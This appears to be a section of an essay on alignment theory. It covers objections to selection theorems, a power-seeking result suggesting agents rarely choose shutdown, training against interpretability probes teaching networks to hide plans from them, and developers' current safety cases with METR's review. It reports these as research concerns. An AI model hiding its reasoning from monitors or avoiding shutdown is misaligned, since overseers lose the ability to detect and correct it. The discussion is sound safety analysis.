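### Objections to the whole approach

Facts about what selection produces can't by themselves show what anyone ought to build, but engineers routinely combine facts with aims. If they don't want a network to track past events, for example, it is useful to know that a network without memory can't. The gap between facts and aims is a bigger problem for Wentworth's hopes for human values. Even if a theorem proved that evolution favours people who care about status, it wouldn't follow that AI systems should help them get it.

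Another objection is that a theorem about every capable agent gives no reason to choose one over another. If they all have world models, the presence of a world model doesn't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. Such a theorem can still keep developers from attempting the impossible, as the lower bound on comparison sorting does for programmers. But to choose between designs, they need theorems about conditions they can control, such as which tasks an agent faces, how much memory it has and how training rewards it.

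Theorems about *most* agents seem more useful for deciding what to build but have a similar weakness. Thorstad discusses one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Suppose an agent that cares enough about the distant future is in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or move to one of nine states that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, at least nine others favour one of those states and fit the training data equally well. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, there is at most a 10% chance that the agent chooses shutdown.

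Thorstad replies that training doesn't work this way. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. This is again the issue of inductive bias. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues: what happens under most variations of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. A developer needs to know which values a particular training process tends to produce.

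The most practical objection is that training against a structure may only hide it. Suppose a developer penalises a network whenever a probe detects plans in its activations. The network can avoid the penalty by storing its plans in a form the probe cannot read. The Seoul workshop summary also mentions probes that a model learns to evade.

The world-model theorems make this worry more specific. If a network still performs well at tasks that require certain information, the network must still contain that information, so a probe that no longer finds it is failing to detect it. If the tasks don't require a structure, the penalty might remove it, but the probe alone can't show whether it has.

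Developers can reduce the problem by using a probe to reject systems rather than to train them. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 50 produce a flaw that the probe detects and one produces a flaw that it misses. Rejecting the 50 leaves one flawed system among the other 50, or 2%. Suppose the developer instead trained the 50 until the probe detected nothing, and this removed the flaw from 40 of them but only hid it in the other ten. Then 11 of the 100 systems would have hidden flaws. But rejection is also a form of selection. A developer who keeps making new systems will eventually get one that passes, whether or not it is sound.

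### How developers argue for safety now

Companies currently rely more on tests and experience than on theory. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the processes used for the current models, and an assessment of the models' alignment.

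The evaluation group METR examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the report.

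Limited capability will stop being a reason for confidence as models improve. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced pervasive misalignment without anyone noticing. This is the claim that a theory of selection could most directly support. To make a stronger claim, Anthropic would need to know which of the many systems that score well in training its methods tend to find.
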